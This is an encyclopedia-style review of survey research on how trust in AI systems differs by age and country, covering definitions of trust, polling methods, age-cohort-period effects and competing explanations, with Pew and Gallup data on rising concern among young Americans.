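# Generational and cultural differences in trust toward AI systems

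## What trust in AI means and how it is measured

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system, or on the companies and governments behind it, when it could fail them. Survey researchers have measured trust in AI in dozens of countries, mostly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They have found that it differs between age groups and between countries, but they disagree about why. They also use the word "trust" for different things, so a gap between young and old on one survey question may not appear on another.

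*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often treat perception, attitude, acceptance and trust as interchangeable. The papers used the word "trust" more than a hundred times on average, although only about one in ten was specifically about trust.

### Trust, reliance and disclosure

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management theory. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose, and a person can have it before acting on it.

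A man on a blood thinner has a headache and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding, so a wrong answer could hurt him. He trusts the chatbot on this question if he is willing to follow its answer, and he relies on it if he then takes or skips the ibuprofen because of that answer. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk when his trust exceeds the risk he perceives in the situation. With the same level of trust, the man might therefore follow the chatbot's advice about a headache pill but ignore its advice about chemotherapy.

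People can rely on an AI system without trusting it. A man with a question about medicine at two in the morning, when the pharmacy is shut, may follow an answer he doubts because he has nothing better. Trust also doesn't always lead to reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions and intentions shape behaviour, with other factors interfering at each step. An operator who trusts an automatic system may still leave it off because time is short or because switching it on is too much trouble. If the man calls a pharmacist before taking anything, he takes much less of a risk, and Mayer and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk on the other party.

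To get a useful answer he also has to type in which blood thinner he takes, and perhaps why. Giving an AI system personal or confidential information like this is called disclosure. The risk here is that an employer or insurer might learn about his heart. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) measured willingness to disclose separately from willingness to rely on AI in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 47-country study from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. For AI in healthcare, 57 percent of people were willing to share information with the system and 48 percent were willing to rely on its output. The researchers attribute the difference to patients expecting to share information as a routine part of care. Both figures record what people say they would do, whereas Mayer and colleagues insist that risk-taking itself has to be measured in actual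 behaviour.

Institutional trust is confidence in the governments and companies that build, use or regulate AI. Biały and colleagues note that it can substitute for trust in the system, as when a patient accepts a diagnostic tool because he trusts the hospital. A person can also trust the system but not the institution. For example, a man may think a chatbot gives accurate information about medicines but that its maker is careless with records. Whether he tells the chatbot about his medical condition may depend less on the chatbot than on the company that stores the conversation and the government that is supposed to regulate that company.

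His general feelings about AI are separate from whether he uses it. He may keep asking it about tablets whether he is excited by the technology or worried that his daughter will lose her job because of it.

All of these describe the man, whereas trustworthiness describes the chatbot and the people who run it. It depends on how often the answers about drug interactions are right and what happens to his data, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Opinion surveys can measure only *perceived* trustworthiness, which is also different from trust. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 58 percent of people saw AI systems as trustworthy, while 46 percent were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to vulnerability, since a person can call a system trustworthy without taking any risk.

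The 1995 definition may not apply to machines, because Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations and restricted trust to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See define trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place this attitude one step before the willingness to act. Both definitions require that the person have something to lose, and both distinguish trusting from acting on trust.

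Lee and See also ask whether trust is appropriate, and call it well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped. Trust has to match capability on each task. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the question of whether you trust someone must include "trust them to do what?" Suppose the chatbot is excellent on common pairs of drugs and poor on doses for people with failing kidneys. A user with middling trust in both kinds of answer might have about the right amount of trust on average, but too little in the first kind and too much in the second.

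A group that trusts AI more than another is not necessarily more gullible or less wise. To tell which group's trust is better calibrated, a researcher needs to know how accurate the system is at the tasks each group gives it, which opinion polls don't measure.

### What the polls ask

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks about feelings toward AI. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), as in earlier surveys, it asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The man with the headache could choose "more concerned" and still follow the chatbot's advice the same evening. Pew has also measured institutional trust with separate questions, asking Americans how far they trusted various countries and institutions to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, 2025).

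The polling firm Ipsos asks people in its AI Monitor whether they agree with statements about AI. This format is open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The communications firm Edelman asks directly about trust in AI.

Gillespie and colleagues come closest to the 1995 definition by asking "How willing are you to trust AI" on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. Each respondent first read about one of four things, assigned at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. The overall figure of 46 percent willing combines the answers for all four, which ranged from 42 percent for hiring and promotion to 52 percent for healthcare. The study's headline figure of 54 percent "wary" includes 19 percentage points from people who chose the middle of the scale, neither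 willing nor unwilling.

The polling company Morning Consult asks two trust questions that measure different things, so their results can look contradictory. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that 63 percent of US adults trusted AI only a little or not at all in May 2026. In April, however, people who trusted a leading AI brand outnumbered those who distrusted it by 8.5 percentage points, on average across ten brands. The first figure counts "a little" as distrust. The second comes from asking whether people trust a named brand to do the right thing, which is closer to institutional trust, and it leaves out answers from people without an opinion, which were 58 percent of the total for the average brand.

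| Survey | What it asks about | Sample | Method | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 3,488 US adults | Standing panel; mainly online, some by telephone | 22–28 June 2026 |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Trust in countries and institutions to regulate AI (March); awareness and reactions (June) | 3,605 and 5,023 US adults | Same panel, recruited by random sampling of home addresses | 24–30 March and 9–15 June 2025 |
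| Gillespie and colleagues | Willingness to trust an AI application | 48,340 adults in 47 countries, 1,001 to 1,098 in each | Commercial online panels, matched to national figures on age, gender and region | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 |
| Laughlin, general survey | How much people trust AI | 1,048 US adults | Nationally representative survey | 6 May 2026 |
| Laughlin, brand tracking | Trust in a named AI brand to do the right thing | 700 to 5,000 a month per brand and country, in 40+ countries | Continuous daily surveys | Mainly up to 30 April 2026 |

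These differences are easy to overlook when a report combines surveys, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* does by drawing on Ipsos, Pew and the Melbourne and KPMG study in a single chapter on public opinion. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet. Gallup is trying to collect some in 2026 by polling people in more than 140 countries, but they note that a question that makes sense where most people know about AI may confuse people where few do. A question that measures the same thing in every group has what methodologists call measurement invariance. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators put their questions into each language and back into English, which helps keep the wording consistent but cannot guarantee that people in Lagos and Helsinki understand "trust" in the same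 way.

### Age, cohort and period effects

Polls usually report trust by age band, but a difference between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds can come from either age or generation. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. For example, people may grow more careful once they take several medicines, and today's young people would then do the same when they reach that stage. A cohort effect comes from when a person was born and stays with them as they age, as it might for people who had a smartphone at twelve.

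A period effect is a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time. Pew's series has a likely example. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent at the start of August 2023. In under eight months hardly anyone moves into a new stage of life and few people are replaced by a younger generation, so neither ageing nor births can explain the jump. (The national figure cannot show whether every age group moved.)

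A single survey, however large, cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort. In a 2026 survey, everyone aged 25 was born in about 2001 and everyone aged 65 in about 1961, so a respondent's age also identifies their cohort. A single survey also cannot show change over time.

Repeating a survey does not fully separate the effects of age from those of generation. For example, a 2026 survey might find that 60 percent of 25-year-olds and 40 percent of 65-year-olds trust AI, a fall of half a percentage point for each year of age. A 2036 survey might then find 60 percent among the new 25-year-olds and 55 percent among the original group, now aged 35. These results could mean that people lose half a point of trust with each year they age. They could also mean that each birth year is permanently half a point more trusting than the one before, while trust falls by half a point a year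 across the whole population. Both explanations fit all of these numbers exactly and predict the same results for 2046.

This is because age equals the survey year minus the birth year. If you add a steady slope to the effects of age and birth year and subtract the same slope from the effect of the survey year, the predictions stay the same. More data therefore cannot show which set of effects is correct. A researcher has to bring in an assumption from outside the data, for example that nothing happened in those ten years to lower everybody's trust. Sudden jumps are easier to attribute than slow trends, which is why the Pew example works.

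Repeated polls that interview different people each time can show a trend in a population, but not how many people changed their minds, since gains and losses of trust may cancel out. This limit applies to Gillespie and colleagues' comparison of 17 countries in 2022 and 2024.

### Group averages and individuals

Suppose 60 percent of people in one country are willing to trust AI and 40 percent in another, a wide gap. If people from the two countries are paired at random, both give the same answer in 48 percent of pairs, and only the person from the less trusting country is willing in 16 percent. Only the remaining 36 percent of pairs match the national difference, with the person from the more trusting country willing and the other not.

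Gillespie and colleagues highlight a difference between groups only when it is big enough, for instance when group membership accounts for at least 3 percent of the variation in people's answers. They follow a convention in which 14 percent is a large effect. Even an effect of that size leaves about 86 percent of the variation unexplained, so someone's nationality or age is a poor guide to whether that person trusts a chatbot.

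The averages are uncertain, and more so for age groups than for whole samples. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for its 3,488 respondents, meaning that in 95 out of 100 such samples the result would fall within 1.8 points of the true figure. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so it is larger for smaller groups. For an age group that makes up a fifth of the sample, the margin is about 4 points. For the difference between two such groups, it is nearly 6 points.

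The Melbourne and KPMG study surveyed about a thousand people per country, so some age groups within a country are very small. Seven percent of the German sample was aged 18 to 24, or about 70 people, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if they were a random sample. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, only 1 percent was 65 or older, or around ten people in each country.

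With so few respondents, the usual formula for confidence intervals becomes unreliable. The research group Epoch AI (2026), which polled 2,021 US adults with Ipsos in March 2026, replaced the formula in August because it could produce negative bounds or zero-width intervals for small subgroups. If all ten people in a group say they trust AI, their answers don't vary, so the old formula gives 100 percent with no uncertainty. The new method, the 90 percent Wilson score interval, gives a range of 79 to 100 percent for the true share.

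## Five explanations of why groups differ

Some differences between groups are far too large to be sampling error. In October 2025, 59 percent of Britons aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 18 percent of those aged 55 and over, according to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. (These are the two groups into which the International Monetary Fund sorts countries.)

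Researchers, companies and think tanks explain such gaps in five main ways. Some point to people's experience with AI, and others to their confidence in institutions, their economic prospects or their culture. The surveys themselves may also produce much of the gap.

### Experience

An obvious reason to trust a machine is that it has worked before. *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI*, by Edelman executive Gary Grossman, calls hands-on experience "the fastest route to trust". Someone who has never used a chatbot can judge it only by what others say. Once they try it, they learn what it does well, and if it helps, they give it more to do and learn more. The man on the blood thinner might start by asking the chatbot things he already knows about his medicine. If the answers are right, he may go on to a question he can't answer himself.

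Grossman's evidence is that trust in AI in Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US was 36 to 45 percentage points higher among people who said generative AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who said it had made no difference. He also argues that distrust comes mostly from anticipation, because only 18 percent of people who reject the growing use of AI reported a very bad experience with it. But Edelman asked only people who use generative AI about bad experiences, so the figure leaves out anyone who tried it once and gave up.

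In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* makes a related case for a national programme of AI education. In its polling, the most common answer for the main barrier to adoption was a lack of trust in AI outputs, named by 38 percent. Nearly half of adults had not used a generative AI tool in the past year.

If this explanation is right, younger people trust AI more mostly because they use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of people under 35 used AI tools regularly, compared with less than half of those aged 55 and over. A 70-year-old with as much practice as a 25-year-old should trust AI about as much, and the age gap in trust should close as older people come to use AI as much as younger people do. Differences in trust between countries should also follow differences in use.

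A more cautious version of this explanation is that experience raises trust in good systems and lowers it in bad ones.

### Institutions

Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, even one they use often. The man on the blood thinner doesn't know whether the company tested its chatbot on drug interactions. But he may have a view on whether the company is honest and whether a regulator would punish it for selling something dangerous. If he believes someone competent oversees the company, he can trust the chatbot without knowing much about it.

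Gillespie and colleagues are the main proponents of this explanation, since confidence in institutions was the strongest predictor in their statistical model of trust in AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, cites earlier research linking people's support for developing AI to their trust in the scientists behind it.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, add that institutions can change how people interpret a fact about an AI system. For example, China restricts access to ChatGPT. A Chinese user who trusts the government may take the restriction as a sign that ChatGPT is risky, while one who distrusts the government may take it as a sign that ChatGPT is independent. Huang and colleagues surveyed 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. The Chinese model DeepSeek had a larger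 advantage over ChatGPT in emotional trust among people with more trust in institutions. The sample leaned towards young students, and the survey did not measure how people interpreted the restrictions, so that part of the explanation remains a theory.

Whether institutional trust explains trust in AI depends on which institutions people have in mind. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark with Romania. Danes were 28 to 45 percentage points more likely to trust their government, parliament and legal system, yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 in Denmark. Romanians also rated the safeguards around AI more highly. At least for these two countries, the explanation works only if institutional trust means confidence in how AI is governed, rather than trust in the state as a whole. That version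 is harder to test, because people who already like AI may rate its safeguards generously.

Kiss and Rosa-García propose a different role for institutions in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025). Using the Melbourne and KPMG data, they found that people in less democratic countries trusted AI more. They suggest that people used to unexplained decisions from officials may demand fewer explanations from machines, and that people who defer to authority may also defer to AI. On this account, someone could accept AI out of habit without much confidence in whoever runs it.

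The age gap should then match a gap in confidence. Gillespie and colleagues found that 61 percent of the youngest group thought AI needed regulation, compared with 79 percent of people aged 55 and over, which may mean that younger people are more comfortable with the current situation. Trust should also change after events such as a new law or a scandal at an AI company, even if nobody's use of AI has changed.

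### Economic prospects

One explanation is that people's trust in AI depends on whether they expect to gain or lose from it. A translator who expects AI to take her work has reason to doubt that the people deploying it have her interests in mind, even if it translates well. A shopkeeper who uses the same system to sell abroad for the first time has much less reason to doubt their intentions.

The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists write for the public, applies this reasoning to countries. It points out that in Ipsos polling, every country with an income per person below about $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, whereas richer countries were more cautious. Singapore was an exception, being both rich and optimistic. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which the Observatory cites, also found less optimism about AI's economic impact in more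 developed countries. It suggests several possible reasons:

- People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills, while people in richer ones think of lost jobs.
- Workers in richer countries know information technology better and may be more aware of its dangers.
- Generative AI automates service tasks, which are more common in richer countries.

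The AI company Anthropic reached a similar view after interviewing 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude. Worry about jobs and the economy predicted users' overall feelings about AI better than any other concern, and the company suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as "a ladder up". It adds that Claude users in those countries may be optimistic because they are unusually keen early adopters, or because AI has not reached their workplaces yet. Regional differences in worry were sometimes small, with 21.5 percent of interviewees in South Asia raising jobs and the economy compared with 22.5 percent in Western Europe.

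Personal income also matters, but so does the country people live in. Across the five countries in Edelman's poll, 54 percent of people on low incomes and 31 percent of those on high incomes expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. But 47 percent of high-income Americans expected this, compared with 36 percent of low-income Chinese people. Among employees, 50 percent of those who said AI was making their jobs more secure embraced its growing use, compared with 21 percent of those who said it was making their jobs less secure. Embracing AI isn't the same as trusting it, so the explanation is incomplete without a link between the two.

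This explanation fits age differences a little awkwardly. A retired person has no job to lose, while a 22-year-old looking for a first job may have a great deal to lose. If fear of losing work were the only cause, trust should rise around retirement. A defender of the explanation could reply that young people have more years in which to benefit and better chances of learning new skills.

### Culture

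In the 2015 Japanese film *Sayonara*, a robot companion reads poems to a dying woman, while in American films such as *The Terminator*, machines threaten to dominate people. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) trace this difference to ideas about the self. In what psychologists call an independent model, a person is a separate individual who acts on a mostly passive environment. In an interdependent model, people adjust to their surroundings, and the two influence each other. AI is part of the environment, so people with an independent model should want to control it, and people with an interdependent model should be more interested in connecting with it.

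Ge and colleagues first asked people to choose which of seven pictures showed their ideal relationship between a person and the environment. Chinese respondents preferred a more influential environment than European Americans did. In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese each read about an imagined AI system, such as one that manages a home or helps a team work together. They then said how important it was to control the system and to feel connected with it, and chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

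Eighty-two percent of the Chinese respondents wanted an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 44 percent of African Americans and 24 percent of European Americans. For an AI with autonomy, the shares were 76, 48 and 28 percent. Chinese respondents also cared less about control and much more about connection than European Americans did. Both American groups live under the same national laws, so the laws themselves can't explain the difference between them, although how much each group trusts those laws could. The samples were small, and the Chinese respondents were on average nearly nine years younger than the European Americans.

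The study measured what people want from AI, not whether they trust it. It can explain differences in trust only if we assume that people depend more readily on a system that fits their expectations. Under that assumption, groups would differ in *which* AI they trust. For example, people in Beijing might trust a home assistant more if it takes the initiative, while people in Ohio might trust it less.

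Ge and colleagues also allow that culture can vary with age as well as geography. If people who grew up talking to devices think about machines differently from their grandparents, the age gap is a cohort effect. Cultural differences between countries should also change slowly, and should remain between countries with equal wealth and equal public confidence in institutions.

### Measurement

Researchers usually mention measurement as a caveat to their own results, but it can also explain why groups appear to differ. In the strongest version of this explanation, people in two countries might be equally willing to depend on AI, yet surveys show a large gap because they reach different kinds of people in each country or because people in the two countries answer differently.

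Which country appears to use AI more can depend on the survey, as it does for Denmark and Romania. The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, found that 48.4 percent of Danes and 17.8 percent of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest and lowest shares in the EU. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 57 percent of Danes and 62 percent of Romanians used AI at least every few months. Lucau and colleagues note that the Melbourne and KPMG question covered all AI, not just generative AI, and that online panels in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and university-educated people. In the Romanian sample, 56 percent had a degree.

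Suppose 60 percent of graduates and 40 percent of everyone else in a country trust AI, and a fifth of the population are graduates. The national figure is then 44 percent. A panel in which 56 percent are graduates would give a figure of 51 percent, even if everyone answered honestly. Weighting the answers by education would correct this, but only if the graduates and non-graduates on the panel resemble those who aren't on it. Online panels could make the age gap look smaller than it is, because they miss the older people who are least comfortable with computers.

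Groups may also use the answer options differently. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal worldwide, and often the same people report both. These people may have mixed feelings, or they may tend to agree with any statement they are given, which is called acquiescence. One remedy is to develop a questionnaire in more than one country from the start. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) did this with a trust scale built from surveys in China and the United States.

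### What each explanation predicts

These are the predictions each explanation would make if it were the main cause.

| Explanation | Age gaps | Country gaps | Change over time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Mostly reflect use, and close as older people use AI more | Trust is higher where more people use AI | Trust rises as use spreads, provided the systems work well | Practised users rely on AI more, or at least choose better when to rely on it |
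| Institutions | Match differences in confidence in those who build and regulate AI | Match confidence in AI governance, and depend on who made the system | Trust moves with laws, scandals and changes of government | People rely on and disclose more to systems from institutions they trust |
| Economic prospects | Trust is lowest among people with most to lose at work, whatever their age | Trust is higher where people expect AI to raise their incomes | Trust falls when AI threatens jobs and rises when gains spread | People use AI where it pays and resist it where it threatens them |
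| Culture | Differences between generations last as people age | Gaps remain between countries with similar wealth and institutions | Trust changes slowly | Groups prefer different kinds of AI and different degrees of control |
| Measurement | Change with the question and the sample | Shrink or reverse with better samples and comparable questions | Apparent trust can jump when the survey method changes | Groups differ less in what they do than in what they say |

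### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations can apply at the same time. A person may discover through use that AI saves her money, in which case experience and economic gain both help explain her trust. The Tony Blair Institute combines experience with institutions in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, arguing that the public needs both systems that work reliably and confidence in the intentions behind them, and that marketing cannot supply either. Measurement error can add to or hide a real difference, whatever its cause.

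Culture and institutions are especially hard to separate, because a history of bad government can become part of a culture. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that trust formed differently across European regions. In Southern Europe, use depended almost entirely on perceived benefits, and the study suggests that a heritage of low trust in institutions may explain this. The finding could be evidence for culture, institutions or economic gain.

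### Where they conflict

The explanations differ most on whether using AI more raises trust. The experience explanation predicts that it does, but one economic argument is that workers who know the technology better see more of its dangers. Edelman's comparison of people AI has helped with people it hasn't can't show which is right, since people who already trust AI may use it more and notice more benefits. Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students using GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code. Their trust tended to rise right after they tried it and fall after longer use on a project. Among those whose trust had risen at first, 49 percent trusted it still more after the project and 40 percent trusted it less. This fits the cautious version of the experience explanation,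 in which people learn a tool's limits as well as its strengths.

The explanations also make different predictions for whole populations. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 percent in 2022 to 67 percent in 2024, while people's average view of whether AI laws were adequate did not change. Trust would have grown over those two years if it depended only on experience, and changed little if it depended only on institutions. Other polls show different trends. Edelman found higher trust in all five of its countries in October 2025 than in November 2023, although the rise ranged from 14 points in Brazil to 2 in the US, which is within the margin of error. Ipsos found that attitudes in 32 countries had changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023.

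Researchers also dispute whether gaps between countries remain when they compare countries with similar wealth and institutions. The gaps should remain if culture explains them, but mostly disappear if economic prospects or institutions are the main cause. Kiss and Rosa-García ran a comparison of this kind with democracy. Without controls, a country five points lower on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.9 points higher on the seven-point trust scale. After they controlled for income per person, age, gender, education and AI literacy, the difference fell to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. For *perceived trustworthiness*, it fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 points but remained significant, and the link remained when they added an index of how individualistic each country is.

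With 47 countries and 11 predictors, the full model has little information about each predictor. Rich countries also tend to be democratic and individualistic, which makes the effects of wealth, democracy and individualism hard to separate. If people who trust AI are more likely to learn about it, controlling for AI literacy removes part of the difference that the researchers want to explain.

Finally, the explanations disagree about whether groups that report different levels of trust in AI also behave differently. In Edelman's poll, 67 percent of people who trusted AI said they would be comfortable letting it manage their finances, compared with 11 percent of those who distrusted it. But the same questionnaire measured both trust and comfort, so people who habitually choose high numbers would score higher on both. Experiments that record whether people follow an AI system's advice avoid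 this problem.

Even then, a survey could be right about a gap in trust that does not appear in behaviour. Workers may rely on a system they distrust because their employer requires it. The link between trust and use may also be stronger in some places than in others. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* reports a link of 0.59 in Western and Central Europe and 0.21 in Southern Europe, where zero would mean no link. If those figures are right, the same difference in trust could lead to a larger difference in use in Western and Central Europe than in Southern Europe.

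## Do younger people trust AI more than older people?

Younger people usually report more trust in AI than older people when asked about it directly in surveys. In the United States, however, they are no longer clearly less worried about AI than older people, even though they use it more. This fits poorly with the idea that people come to trust AI by using it.

### American concern from 2021 to 2026

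Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age. The table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
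| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| Gap between oldest and youngest | 12 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

In 2021, Americans aged 65 and over were 12 percentage points more likely than those under 30 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap grew to 20 points by 2024, then shrank to 4 by 2026 because concern among young adults rose by 16 points. Concern in the oldest group was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026. The margin of error for two groups of roughly this size is nearly 6 points, so the 2026 survey doesn't establish that the oldest Americans are still more concerned than the youngest.

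Comparing only the oldest and youngest people also misses that concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. They are now the least concerned group, 8 points below the under-30s. McClain and Park don't explain this fall, and it doesn't follow from the usual accounts of older people and technology.

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, so that year's jump in the national figure was a period effect. Over the next three years, concern rose by 13 points in the youngest group but fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64.

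### Changed minds or new people?

Between 2021 and 2026, the older members of the 18-to-29 group moved into the next age group, and people who had been 13 to 17 in 2021 replaced them. In principle, if these new adults were gloomier, they could have raised the figure without anybody changing their mind.

People who turned 18 after the 2021 survey are very unlikely to account for the whole rise in concern among under-30s, from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. If each year of age contains about as many people as the next, these newcomers, aged 18 to 22, make up five-twelfths of the 2026 group. Suppose the rest, aged 23 to 29, were as concerned as other under-30s in 2021 and stayed that way. They would contribute 18 of the group's 55 percentage points, and the newcomers would have to contribute the other 37. For that to happen, 89 percent of the newcomers would have to be more concerned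 than excited, and no age group in the series has come close to that share.

About seven-twelfths of the people who were under 30 in 2021 were still under 30 in 2026, in an age band where 55 percent were mainly concerned. The rest were 30 to 34, in a band where 51 percent were. If they answered like others in their bands, about 53 percent of the original group were mainly concerned in 2026, compared with 31 percent in 2021. At least 22 in every 100 would then have moved to that answer, and more if some people moved away from it. The older band also includes people in their late forties, who may differ from those in their early thirties, but even if only 40 percent of the 30-to-34-year-olds were mainly concerned, the figure for the whole group would be 49 percent.

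A fixed age effect can't explain this pattern, because 25-year-olds in 2026 answered differently from 25-year-olds in 2021, and a fixed cohort effect can't either, because people born in the same years changed their answers. Something during those five years affected young adults more than others, but the series can't show whether this was because they were young or because of when they were born. For example, a bad market for first jobs would worry anyone who was 22 at the time, while encountering ChatGPT halfway through a degree might affect one generation's views for life. Both would have raised concern among under-30s by 2026, and their effects would differ only as these people got older.

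### Using AI more and expecting worse

Young Americans use AI chatbots more than older Americans, but they are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Sixty-six percent of under-30s used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of people aged 65 and over. Forty-eight percent of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35 percent of the oldest group.

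Part of that difference comes from older people more often having no firm view. Among those aged 65 and over, 21 percent weren't sure what AI would do to society, compared with 8 percent of under-30s. Among people who gave a view, 52 percent of the youngest and 44 percent of the oldest expected harm, so the gap falls from 13 points to 8. On a question in the same survey about what AI would do to people personally, the gap is 9 points among everyone and less than 3 among those with a view. Older Americans are more often unsure what AI will do to them but not much more hopeful, with only 17 percent expecting it to be good for them.

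The simple version of the experience explanation predicts that the groups that use AI most will trust it most. Across American age groups, the heaviest users are the most pessimistic about AI's effects, although people can expect AI to cause harm and still trust a chatbot's answers. Young and old people also differ in many other ways, so it may be fairer to look at what happens as a group's use grows. Pew's figures for 2024 and 2026 allow a rough test of both the experience explanation and the rival idea that fear for jobs is behind the change.

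| Age | Use chatbots, % | Expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs, % | More concerned than excited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 → 66 | 61 → 73 | 39 → 55 |
| 30–49 | 41 → 61 | 66 → 74 | 47 → 51 |
| 50–64 | 25 → 42 | 69 → 72 | 56 → 47 |
| 65 and over | 12 → 23 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 59 |

Chatbot use rose by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest, but concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and not at all among the oldest. The two middle groups took up chatbots fastest, and concern rose slightly in one and fell in the other. Growth in use therefore predicts almost nothing here. (Pew reworded its question about chatbot use between the two surveys, so the increases are approximate.)

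Expectations about jobs fit the changes in concern about AI better. The share of people expecting fewer jobs rose most among under-30s, followed by those aged 30 to 49, those 65 and over, and those 50 to 64. Changes in concern followed the same order. With only four groups, the orders would match by chance one time in 24, so this isn't strong evidence. Fear of job losses also can't fully explain concern about AI. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect job losses but less concerned about AI, and people 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses but the most concerned.

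### What happens among the young

Comparisons between age groups can hide differences within them. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), based on a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, compares young people who use AI every day with those who never do. Forty-four percent of daily users said AI made them feel excited, compared with 4 percent of non-users. Eighteen percent of daily users said it made them feel angry, compared with 59 percent of non-users. This pattern fits the experience explanation, but people who already like AI will also use it more.

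Young people became less excited about AI between 2025 and 2026, and a change in how often they used it can't explain the fall. They used it about as often in both years, with just over half using it at least weekly, but the share who felt excited about it fell by 14 points to 22 percent and the share who felt angry rose by 9 points to 31 percent. Excitement fell by 18 points even among daily users. Some of the daily users of 2026 may have been occasional users a year earlier, so this doesn't prove that people who already used AI daily became less excited.

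The evidence better fits the more cautious version, in which people also learn a system's faults. Someone who uses a chatbot every week gains experience over a year, even if they don't use it more often. In Gallup's survey, the share who agreed that AI helps people finish work faster fell by 10 points, to 56 percent. In the February Pew data, about three in ten chatbot users under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about one in ten users aged 65 and over. Gillespie and colleagues found that among employees in 17 countries, average trust in AI at work slipped from 4.5 to 4.3 on their scale between 2022 and 2024, as AI spread through workplaces. The researchers suspect that people were adjusting to errors they had seen for themselves. These findings don't rule out the simpler explanation that a year of alarming news about AI lowered excitement, including among people who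 had never had a problem with their chatbot.

Most of young people's fear about jobs seems to concern the future. In a poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3 percent had lost a job to AI, another 24 percent knew someone affected, and 61 percent knew nobody whom AI had replaced (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). Nearly half of young people nevertheless expect AI to hurt their careers, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Gallup found that the share of employed young people who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37 to 48 percent in a year.

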